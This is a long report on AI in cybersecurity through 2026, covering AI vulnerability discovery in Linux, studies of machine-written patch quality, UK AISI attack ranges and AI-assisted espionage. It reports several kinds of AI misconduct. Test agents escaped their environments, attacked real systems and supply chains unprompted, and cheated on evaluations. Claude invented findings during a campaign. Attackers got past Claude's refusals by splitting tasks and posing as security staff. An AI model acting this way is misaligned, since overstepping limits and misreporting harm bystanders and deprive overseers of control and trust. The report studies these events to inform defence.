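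Three-quarters of the suspected flaws were real, which is a very low false alarm rate for a search that begins with reading code. In 2025, Theori had put the false alarm rate of the conventional code scanner in RoboDuck at around 99.9%. More than half of the reproduced flaws also led to root access, whereas Mayhem's scan of Debian had produced fewer than two break-ins per hundred bugs. This comparison is rough, because Mayhem tested whatever programs it was given, while OpenAI's scouts chose code where a mistake was likely to matter.

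OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost at $1.2 million, based on the prices the company charges customers to use its models. That is $1,279 per flaw, including the search, the exploit and the patch. An earlier run in July with the model GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 such flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each.

OpenAI spent more than twice as much in October and found nearly six times as many flaws. Extra spending usually yields fewer flaws per dollar because the easiest ones are found first, and the kernel had also had three more months of fixes. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from a better model or a better-organised search rather than the larger budget.

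OpenNET compared the $1,279 cost with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests such as Pwn2Own pay for one exploit of this type. The comparison understates the system's cost, because the $1,279 leaves out the salaries of the people who built it and checked its output. OpenAI also tried the exploits in the environment of kernelCTF, a Google contest that exposes much less of the kernel to attack, and 21 of them gave root access. Dividing the whole bill by 21 gives about $58,000 per exploit, although the same money also paid for finding hundreds of other flaws worth fixing. One run nearly matched the 26 such exploits that all the human contestants together had demonstrated in kernelCTF during 2026.

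One agent was trying to exploit a kernel bug, but its attempts kept crashing the virtual machine. It traced the crashes to a flaw in QEMU, the program that simulated the computer and kept the experiment isolated, and added the flaw to its report. At the next stage, another agent wrote an exploit for the QEMU flaw.

OpenAI and outside experts also examined 166 of the exploits and identified at least ten techniques that were new to all of them. In 2015 David Brumley said that people would always be needed to think up new attacks, and these techniques are good evidence against that prediction.

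Models from companies other than OpenAI also helped find flaws at this scale. Anthropic reported that many of the bugs its Mythos Preview model had found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, including Linux, according to TechSpot (2026).

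### What happened to the 948 patches

Leong wrote that OpenAI had "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws, and OpenAI's title gives the same impression. But a patch fixes nothing until the kernel's maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into it, accept the change. Radar Digital reported the situation at the end of the ten days:

| Status | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Fix already in the kernel | 61 |
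| Patch in preparation | 43 |
| Under public discussion | 299 |
| None of these | 545 |

The last number is 948 minus the other three. Those three include work that Linux developers had done independently, so maintainers had accepted at most 61 (6%) of OpenAI's patches by then, and probably fewer.

Ten days is a short time, and OpenAI was holding back some of its 948 reports, since sending them all at once would not have helped. It had sent hundreds of reports and proposed patches, starting with the most serious, and planned to handle the rest with partners.

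The kernel's maintainers have also become much faster. TechSpot covered a graph by Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, showing how many CVEs (numbered public records of known flaws) each new version of Linux fixed. The number had been around 500 per version for several years and rose to nearly 2,000 in 2026. Fixing OpenAI's 948 flaws would have taken two versions, or about four months, at the old rate, but would take half a version at the new rate if no other flaws were reported in the meantime.

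Linux is also unusually well staffed, with many companies paying people to work on it. Most open-source projects could not quadruple their output.

### Six difficult repairs

A maintainer could accept a machine's patch in minutes if they could trust it. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the password company 1Password tested how far that trust would be justified. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious flaws in widely used software, including Linux, the Chrome browser and Exim, which delivers email.

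The researchers chose flaws whose official repair had changed several files, functions or paths through the code. They also wanted flaws that had become public very recently. Keith Hoodlet explained to Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that many studies use flaws that are six to eighteen months old, so a model may remember the answer from its training data.

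The researchers tested the models on each flaw under three conditions. The model had one attempt to write a patch, could keep trying using a script that tested for the flaw, or could explore freely. The researchers also wrote nine sets of instructions, some of which gave wrong information about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it. They ran every combination 20 times with each model, which produced 6,480 patches. They then discarded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

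1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The company had expected a success rate above 67%. Wrong information reduced the rate to 15%.

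An attempt cost between $2 and $3, including an automatic check. At the average success rate, a clean patch therefore cost only around $10. That doesn't include the greater expense of finding out which one of every four patches is clean.

The models often closed one route to a flaw but missed another, and they tended to tailor their patches to the example attack they had been shown. Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI features into Java programs, passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. The proper repair was to replace that component with a restricted one, but both models often left it in place and neutralised certain characters in the text. More than a third of the patches that did remove the flaw had some weakness of this sort.

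### Who graded the patches

The study's grading was unreliable. ChatGPT and Claude graded every patch, including their own, and the researchers averaged the two grades. The automatic grades agreed with the researchers' own judgement only 65.9% of the time. That figure appears deep in the original paper, and flyingpenguin's furious blog post, *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), drew attention to it.

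Copy Fail, the Linux flaw in the study, is the clearest case. It allowed local privilege escalation, like the flaws in OpenAI's run. The kernel maintainers' first fix contained an off-by-one error (the kind that allows 17 characters in a space for 16). They corrected it in their next change, but 1Password had given the graders the uncorrected version as the reference answer. Of 783 machine-written patches for Copy Fail, 248 repeated the error, and the graders identified it in 24 of those.

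The blog post called the study false, but the errors it lists mostly made the models look better than they were. The paper reported that 4.5% of patches introduced a new vulnerability. Counting the missed Copy Fail errors would raise that to about 8%. Graders also passed many patches that only moved the Chrome flaw to another part of the code. The 26% is therefore more likely too high than too low for these six flaws. "Disinformation" is also a strange word for a weakness the researchers measured and published themselves, although 1Password should have mentioned the weakness in its summary.

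The post's best objection is that the study had no human baseline. The kernel's maintainers had made the same off-by-one error that appeared in nearly a third of the machine patches. In a second project that the paper discussed, the maintainers replaced a patch from Trail of Bits with one of their own that let a visitor crash the program. Two cases don't show how often people get such repairs wrong, but they make it unfair to compare the models with perfection.

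Reports also differ on how often the models succeeded when all the guidance was correct. 1Password gives 31%, while flyingpenguin quotes 65% from the original paper. 1Password revised its material in October and may have changed what it counted. If the rate is 65%, a company could improve its patches most by diagnosing each flaw carefully before asking for a repair, but if it is 31%, most of the patches would be defective even after a perfect diagnosis.

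### Patches that only stop the crash

Researchers at Northwestern University avoided the problem of unreliable graders by running machine-written patches against tests written by each project's own developers. The study, described in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026), covered 112 past security bugs from 84 open-source projects. The developers had added the tests when they fixed these bugs, to check how the repaired program should behave.

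Patches from the newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the developers' tests only about 61% of the time. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash therefore failed those tests. Many earlier evaluations checked only whether the crash stopped, so they would have counted these failed patches as successes.

One of the bugs caused a crash in PHP, a programming language for websites. A good patch corrected the faulty logic. Another patch made PHP report an error whenever the input looked unusual, which stopped the crash but also rejected input that PHP was supposed to accept. Both patches passed the tests PHP had before the fix.

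The researchers went too far in calling a patch that hides a flaw "strictly worse than no fix at all" on the grounds that it makes people think the problem is solved. A patch that blocks the only known attack still protects users from anyone who copies that attack. But it does harm if the maintainers then close the report and stop looking, as they normally would.

Some agents looked up existing fixes instead of devising their own. One with web access fetched the official fix within its first four actions, then cited the page in its report. Another searched the project's history, found a related fix and copied it almost line for line. Such results overstate how well an agent could fix a zero-day, for which no fix has been published yet. The researchers acknowledged, however, that a good programmer would also search the project's history.

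Other problems made the agents look worse than they were. On the bugs in C and C++, telling the agent how to build and test the program raised its success rate by 20 percentage points. In one case, an agent wrote a correct patch and its own test, but the evaluation rejected the patch because the test conflicted with the developers' file. giovannigatti (2026) found a similar problem in a smaller evaluation of 20 real flaws. Five of the tests rejected valid repairs that differed from the official ones, and correcting those tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points. The best model still fixed only half of the flaws.

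The most careful check of patches came in February 2026, when members of Team Atlanta, which had won AIxCC, tested ten combinations of coding agent and model on the 63 flaws from the final. Each agent received the program, an input that crashed it and the crash report, and had three attempts. The team then checked all 630 patches by hand. According to Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), the best agents correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, or 71%. Claude Code with an older model had correctly repaired 33 in 2025.

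About a fifth of the best agents' patches that passed every automatic test were still wrong, compared with 38% of Claude Code's in 2025. The team found 145 such patches in all. Of these, 55 damaged something else, for example by leaving a function early and skipping the rest of its work. Another 38 stopped the symptom without fixing its cause. One agent enlarged a buffer to prevent the overflow but left the miscounting that had caused it.

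### Why the success rates differ so much

| Test | Flaws | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec, Northwestern | 112 past bugs | The crash stops | about 90% |
| Team Atlanta | 63 contest flaws | People judge the patch correct | about 71% |
| Pogorelec, Northwestern | 112 past bugs | The developers' tests pass | about 61% |
| giovannigatti | 20 real flaws | Security tests pass | 50% |
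| 1Password | 6 complex flaws | No known attack works and nothing else changes | 26% |

The 1Password figure is an average over two models and all conditions, while the others are for the best agent in each test.

The 90% and 61% figures describe the same patches and differ because they define success differently. Difficulty probably explains much of the remaining difference in results. The organisers of AIxCC wanted a broad range of flaws, many with short repairs, whereas 1Password chose flaws whose repairs required changes to several parts of a program. Some of 1Password's instructions to the models were also misleading, unlike Team Atlanta's.

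The 948 Linux patches don't belong in the table because OpenAI counted all the patches its system wrote, whether or not they were correct. If a fifth were subtly wrong, as with the best agents in Team Atlanta's test, about 190 would be bad. OpenAI's model was newer and may well have done better, but the main reason to expect that the patches reaching Linux were good is that people had to review them before sending them on.

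Better checking can replace some of that human work. Team Atlanta had several agents repair the same flaw and asked another agent to pick the best patch. Overall, the chosen patches were at least as good as the best single agent's, and three candidates gave most of the benefit. A correct repair tends to look simpler when compared with one that adds needless checks. Anthropic told 1Password that machines should verify patches by running the program rather than reading the code. It also recommended that experts on the software have the final say for now.

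### The AIxCC systems after the contest

Mayhem's code had stayed private after 2016, but all seven AIxCC finalists agreed to release their systems. According to Zhang and colleagues, the contest's challenges and the infrastructure that ran it are becoming open source too.

The contest systems were also easier to use on other software than in 2016. Adapting each project for the semifinal had taken so much engineering that the organisers switched to the OSS-Fuzz format for the final. A system built for the final could therefore read the build instructions of any project that already used OSS-Fuzz. In 2016, Trail of Bits had to rebuild Linux programs for DECREE before its system could test them.

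The systems survive mainly as separate parts. Team Atlanta rewrote its patching agents and the agent that picks the best patch as free components for OSS-CRS, a platform for cyber reasoning systems, rather than simply copying over the code from its tests. A project can now use a patching agent without adopting a whole contest system that needs thousands of processor cores.

Much of the specialised engineering that teams did for the contest has also become less necessary. In Team Atlanta's test, the choice of model mattered more than the software around it, and all the agents ran with their default settings. The best agent repaired about 45 of the contest's flaws, while the seven finalist systems together had repaired 43 in 2025. The comparison favours the 2026 agents, because they were given a crashing input for each flaw and the finalists had to find the flaws first. Still, the result suggests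 that a general-purpose coding assistant can do most of the repair work that once took a specialised system. Specialised engineering still helps with finding flaws. OpenAI, for example, built a system with several stages to search Linux for them.

Contest participants have moved into similar work elsewhere. Taesoo Kim, the leader of Team Atlanta, and two of his colleagues now list Microsoft as an affiliation. Trail of Bits supplies engineers to check what the machines find in Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for securing open-source software.

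### Thousands of findings, 99 reports

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes that job. Engineers from Trail of Bits reviewed every security issue by hand before sending it to a maintainer, because the models produced many false positives as well as real flaws. The engineers reproduced the evidence, removed duplicates and reconsidered how serious each flaw was. They also checked each finding against the project's documentation, since behaviour that looks like a flaw may be intentional. For example, if the greeting program's manual says that only its owner will ever use it, a long name is only a nuisance.

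GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, and its parent company Microsoft tested a similar process, Codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, reported that it turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked reports for six projects. The six include ImageMagick, which edits pictures, and Netty, which handles network connections. Programmers download the six projects' software more than 20 billion times a month.

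According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model searched the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining flaw and worked out a specific repair before anyone contacted the maintainers. The checking took about two days per project. That is roughly an hour of work for each report the maintainers received if one person checked each project, or most of a working day if all seven worked on it for both days.

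A maintainer of ImageMagick said it normally took 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on the repair. At that rate, 2,000 unchecked findings would keep one person reading full time for six months to a year. Microsoft did most of that work for the maintainers by sending only 99 reports, each with a suggested repair.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws. Only 14 of the fixes had appeared in an official release, so people who relied on released versions were still exposed to the other 41 flaws. A maintainer of Netty said that the bottleneck was now fixing flaws rather than finding them, and that fixing them depended entirely on the maintainers' limited time.

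Projects without such help have to sort through and fix the reported flaws themselves. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, cites a count of 88,601 CVEs published in 2026 by 29 October, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Many of these flaws were in open-source projects, where mostly unpaid volunteers read the reports, write the fixes and publish the new versions. A maintainer typically learns of a flaw through a private message, and might have received only a few such messages a year before AI tools became common.

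GitHub's fund for open-source security is adding $5.5 million in funding and cloud computing credits, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*. The article quotes Kroah-Hartman as saying that "grant funding alone is not going to help" and that overworked maintainers need help sorting and processing the reports. He is probably right, since a volunteer with a day job may have no time for more work even if it is paid, while good reports reduce the work itself.

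Anthropic reached the same conclusion in Project Glasswing, its effort to secure important software with its models. In a May 2026 update, which 1Password quotes, the company wrote that progress is now "limited by how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch".

### One flaw from discovery to installation

In 2026 the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical vulnerability in the programming language PHP. Wiz, another security company, independently found the same flaw and a second one. Repairing both took about two months of coordinated work, according to *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's October account of the programme. PHP's maintainers led the repairs and the release. OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped with research and prepared protections for websites before the flaws became public.

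OpenAI didn't give a time for each step of the PHP repair, but other cases from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea:

| Step | Who does it | Typical time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and prove the flaw | Agents | Minutes to hours | One per 15 minutes in the Linux run |
| Draft a patch | Agents | Under an hour | 45 minutes on average in AIxCC |
| Check the finding | Security researchers | An hour to a day | Codename MDASH |
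| Read the report | Maintainers | 30 to 60 minutes | ImageMagick |
| Agree on a repair and release it | Maintainers and partners | Weeks to months | Two months for PHP |
| Install the new version | Each owner | Days to months | Weekly or monthly update schedules |

The figure for the Linux run is an average over ten days with many agents working at once, so a single flaw may have taken much longer than 15 minutes from start to finish.

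Machines now complete the first two steps in about the time Walker promised. The others take about as long as they did in 2016. Some of the delay is deliberate. PHP's maintainers did not publish their patch as soon as it was ready, because it would have shown attackers where the flaw was while millions of websites were still running the old version. Keeping the flaw secret gave Cloudflare and others time to prepare their protections before the patch came out.

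Secrecy has become riskier, however. Calif and Wiz independently found the same PHP flaw within a short time, so an attacker could have found it too. A two-month delay before release added little danger when an expert needed months to find a flaw. Now that anyone can rent a model that finds them, someone else may discover the same flaw within those two months.

After the release, each website's owner still had to install the new version or rely on a hosting company to install it. Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's programme changed that step. OpenAI let maintainers choose which patches to use, but maintainers cannot control when users update.

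Installing every update immediately would not always be sensible either. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, reviewed 481 kernel flaws made public over about three weeks in July. None justified an emergency update in general, though a few were urgent for particular setups, such as a company that rents out virtual machines on a certain type of AMD processor. Restarting every server for each of the 481 flaws would have caused far more disruption than the flaws themselves were likely to cause.

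In Walker's story, the machine that wrote the patch also decided to install it, 20 seconds after the attack. People made every decision after the discovery of the PHP flaws, and the process took two months.

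## Autonomous attack: tests and recorded cases

Attackers don't have to wait for a maintainer to accept a change or for customers to install it, as defenders do when they repair software. Around the time of the 2016 contest, DARPA official Steven Walker expected attacks to unfold in minutes or seconds, and his colleague Mike Walker expected attackers to lose their advantage. Both forecasts depend on how much of an attacker's work has been automated. The evidence comes from simulated networks, where testers can record every step, and from real break-ins, where investigators see only part of what happened.

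### Thirty-two steps to take over a company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The model has to carry out many steps in a workable order across several computers and recover when a step fails, whereas a capture-the-flag puzzle usually tests one skill.

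One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the office part of that network.

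AISI also tracks a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. If the horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is:

**h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)**

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time, *d*, at eight months, or growth of 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9 times a year. At that rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about an hour and a half in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since done far better than the trend predicted.

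By then the tasks were too easy to measure the best models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model can process per task so that it can compare old and new models. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range that it expected to last. It simulates the network of an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The builders of The Last Ones had deliberately left a way through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)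 explains that Zero Energy had no such route and had stronger security controls.

Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it:

| Model | Range | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
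| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Its median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figures were 15.4 hours and $168, and the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though in July it had found 166 ways to take over a Linux computer. Finding flaws in source code is evidently not enough to carry an attack through a whole network, although AISI thought Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

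Some news coverage contrasted the five hours the fastest run took with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the time needed to build a test doesn't show how long human attackers would need to pass it.

### What the ranges leave out

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched the network or responded. AISI therefore can't say whether the models could have avoided detection, kept their access or done real damage on a live network. The Last Ones was even easier because it had no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.

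A setup error also gave the Astra models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The result is much better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

The simulated company was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or staff. This gave the models less to search but also fewer mistakes to exploit, so it is hard to say whether the simplification made the attack easier or harder. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a model that succeeds every time may be capable of more.

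The lack of defenders matters because there is some evidence that defenders could detect the models' attacks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open ranges published in June, found that the models of that time varied greatly from run to run, lost track during long attacks and left warning signs when defences were active. The first two findings are out of date now that GPT-6.2 Astra has won 12 times in 12 attempts. The third may still hold, because Zero Energy had no defenders.

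Success was less complete on challenges based on real systems. In work with OpenAI, the security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 such challenges. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

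Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and, at a few fixed points, decided whether to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. Claude's work included sorting the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

Anthropic estimated that people did 10 to 20% of the work, and its own examples can be used to check this roughly. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. The human share of the time was between about 1% and 14%, which is within or below Anthropic's estimate. But these examples leave out the work of building the system and choosing whom to attack.

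Anthropic didn't explain what it counted to get 80 to 90%. Ordinary scanning software also sends rapid requests without making any decisions, so the attack's peak pace of several operations a second doesn't prove that an autonomous model was at work, although Anthropic treated it as proof. Better evidence is that Claude read much more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

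Outsiders can't easily check the account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that would let other organisations look for the same intruders. It also sells the kind of AI it recommends for defence. But Anthropic admitted in the report that attackers had got past its safeguards, and it disclosed facts that make the campaign less impressive. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The attackers had to check all its results, and they relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools.

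The campaign is good evidence that software can do most of the work in a real attack. But Anthropic's description of it as "largely executed without human intervention" is too strong, because people approved each major step.

### Break-ins in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reported that they included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, and breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. According to its account, AI had removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals.

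Most of the misuse Anthropic caught earlier was less ambitious. It examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now distinguished the dangerous users. About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to write malicious software. Only 6.5% (about 54) had used it to move through a network after breaking in, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The firm added that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that capable attackers may choose other models to avoid monitoring.

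By late 2026 the NCSC was seeing wider use of the same methods. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", which let language models run much of an attack. Developers originally designed these frameworks to test an organisation's own defences. Attackers reportedly used Artex, the framework drawing the most attention, against the European Commission.

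These cases are close to what EFF staff feared in 2016, when they asked how easily someone could turn a defensive tool into an offensive one. But the NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses the intruders exploited was new.

### Speed, scale and new methods

The simulated and real attacks took hours:

| Attack | Time taken by the AI | Human part |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours (median) | none during the run |
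| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours (median) | none during the run |
| Espionage campaign, finding and using a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Espionage campaign, extracting data | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

Steven Walker's forecast requires an attack in which software makes the choices and gets from break-in to harm within minutes. None of these attacks did that, although individual actions take a fraction of a second. Defenders could interrupt an attack that takes four hours if they watch their network around the clock, but not if they read their alerts the next morning.

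The change in scale is clearer. A method that works on one target in ten is of little use to an attacker who can try only three, but it yields about 30 break-ins for one who can try 300. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* likewise attributes the success of Artex and similar frameworks to persistence and the number of attempts. When each attempt takes little effort, organisations once too small to bother with also become worth attacking. EFF staff had predicted the same for obscure thermostats.

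New kinds of attack have so far appeared mainly in tests. OpenAI's agents devised techniques for exploiting Linux that were new to the experts who examined the techniques, and the Astra models did original research in Zero Energy. The NCSC found nothing comparable in the incidents it described in November. One reason may be that old weaknesses still work, so attackers don't need to invent anything. A new attack is also more likely to go unnoticed. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals much.

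### From disclosure to exploitation

Mike Walker's forecast depends partly on the time between the publication of a flaw and the first attack on it. This interval is hard to measure because the first recorded attack is only the earliest one anybody noticed, so better detection alone would shorten the measured interval. An average also covers only the flaws that attackers used, so it can fall because attackers have become quicker or because investigators have started to include different flaws.

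British officials made a rougher comparison between the number of patches and the number of attacks. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, noted that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

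Three weeks later the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in attacks assisted by AI. Both statements can be true if attackers were using AI to break in through old weaknesses rather than to exploit the many newly published flaws. The comparison is mildly encouraging for defenders, but it covers only a few months.

### Agents that left their tests

Some unauthorised attacks in 2026 began during laboratory security evaluations. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems while being tested, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

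During a routine AISI test, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's summary. The institute later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack without being told to. Such attacks target software that other people rely on.

AISI had already reported warning signs. In April it reported that an agent in a closed test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was. In July it reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that looks for any way to reach its goal may find one that its testers did not know existed.

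AISI disclosed the incident, changed the security of its test environment and published an account of the remaining work. It also built simulations, which involved no real systems, to measure the behaviour safely. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of them, more often than earlier OpenAI models (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). When AISI ran Zero Energy in November, it kept internet access off throughout.

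In October AISI also set out the technical practices that it thought AI developers most urgently needed. The EFF staff had called for such guidelines in 2016, partly because they feared an accidental release. The accidental escapes in 2026 came from people who were trying to make AI safer, though they did not involve the self-spreading worm that the EFF staff had described.

### How much time safeguards buy

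The companies that run today's strongest models can refuse requests, monitor accounts and ban users. The spies who used Claude in 2025 got past its refusals by posing as employees of security firms and splitting the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic eventually noticed because the activity went on for so long.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in a test that used known tricks for bypassing safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who made 12 such requests could still expect about one to work, so a company also has to notice repeated attempts. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and reserves its most permissive version for security professionals it has approved.

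None of this restrains someone who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without supervision. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open models matched the hacking ability of closed ones released four to seven months earlier, a lag that had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra by late September 2026, so if the lag stays the same, an open model of similar ability would appear between late January and late April 2027. Safeguards on the leading models can delay wide access to such abilities by months, which helps only if defenders use the time.

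### Who gains

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that AI would help attackers more because defenders can't yet use it as freely. An attacker whose agent fails loses perhaps a few hundred dollars, while a company whose agent wrongly shuts down a server may lose a day's business. Even with better models, the company therefore wants a person to approve the shutdown, and the approval takes time.

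Defenders, however, can search for flaws before attackers do. They have the source code and a map of their own network, and they don't need to hide. AISI spent two weeks using advanced models to look for faulty settings in a copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Software makers can do the same before they release a product, when repairs don't disrupt users.

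How much repairing weaknesses helps depends on how many remain. Suppose a network has 200 weaknesses, any of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker's agent has a one-in-five chance of finding each. If *n* weaknesses remain, the chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Removing 95% of them leaves ten, and the attacker still succeeds 89% of the time. Removing 99% leaves two and cuts the chance to 36%. Because the attacker needs only one weakness, nearly all the benefit comes from the last few repairs.

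But this calculation assumes that the attacker and the defender overlook different things. If both use the same model, the attacker's agent will tend to miss what the defender's agent missed, so a thorough search by the defender helps far more. The protection lasts until a better model can find some of the remaining ten. Much therefore depends on who gets each new model first and whether defenders finish their repairs before attackers get an equally good one.

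Four to seven months would be long enough to develop a repair like the one to PHP, which took two months, and for a well-run website to install it. But searching code does not fix reused passwords or forgotten servers, and the recorded attacks of 2026 mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. On this evidence, AI has so far widened the security gap between careful and careless organisations more than it has changed the overall balance between attackers and defenders.

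Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the day of the Zero Energy results, that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.
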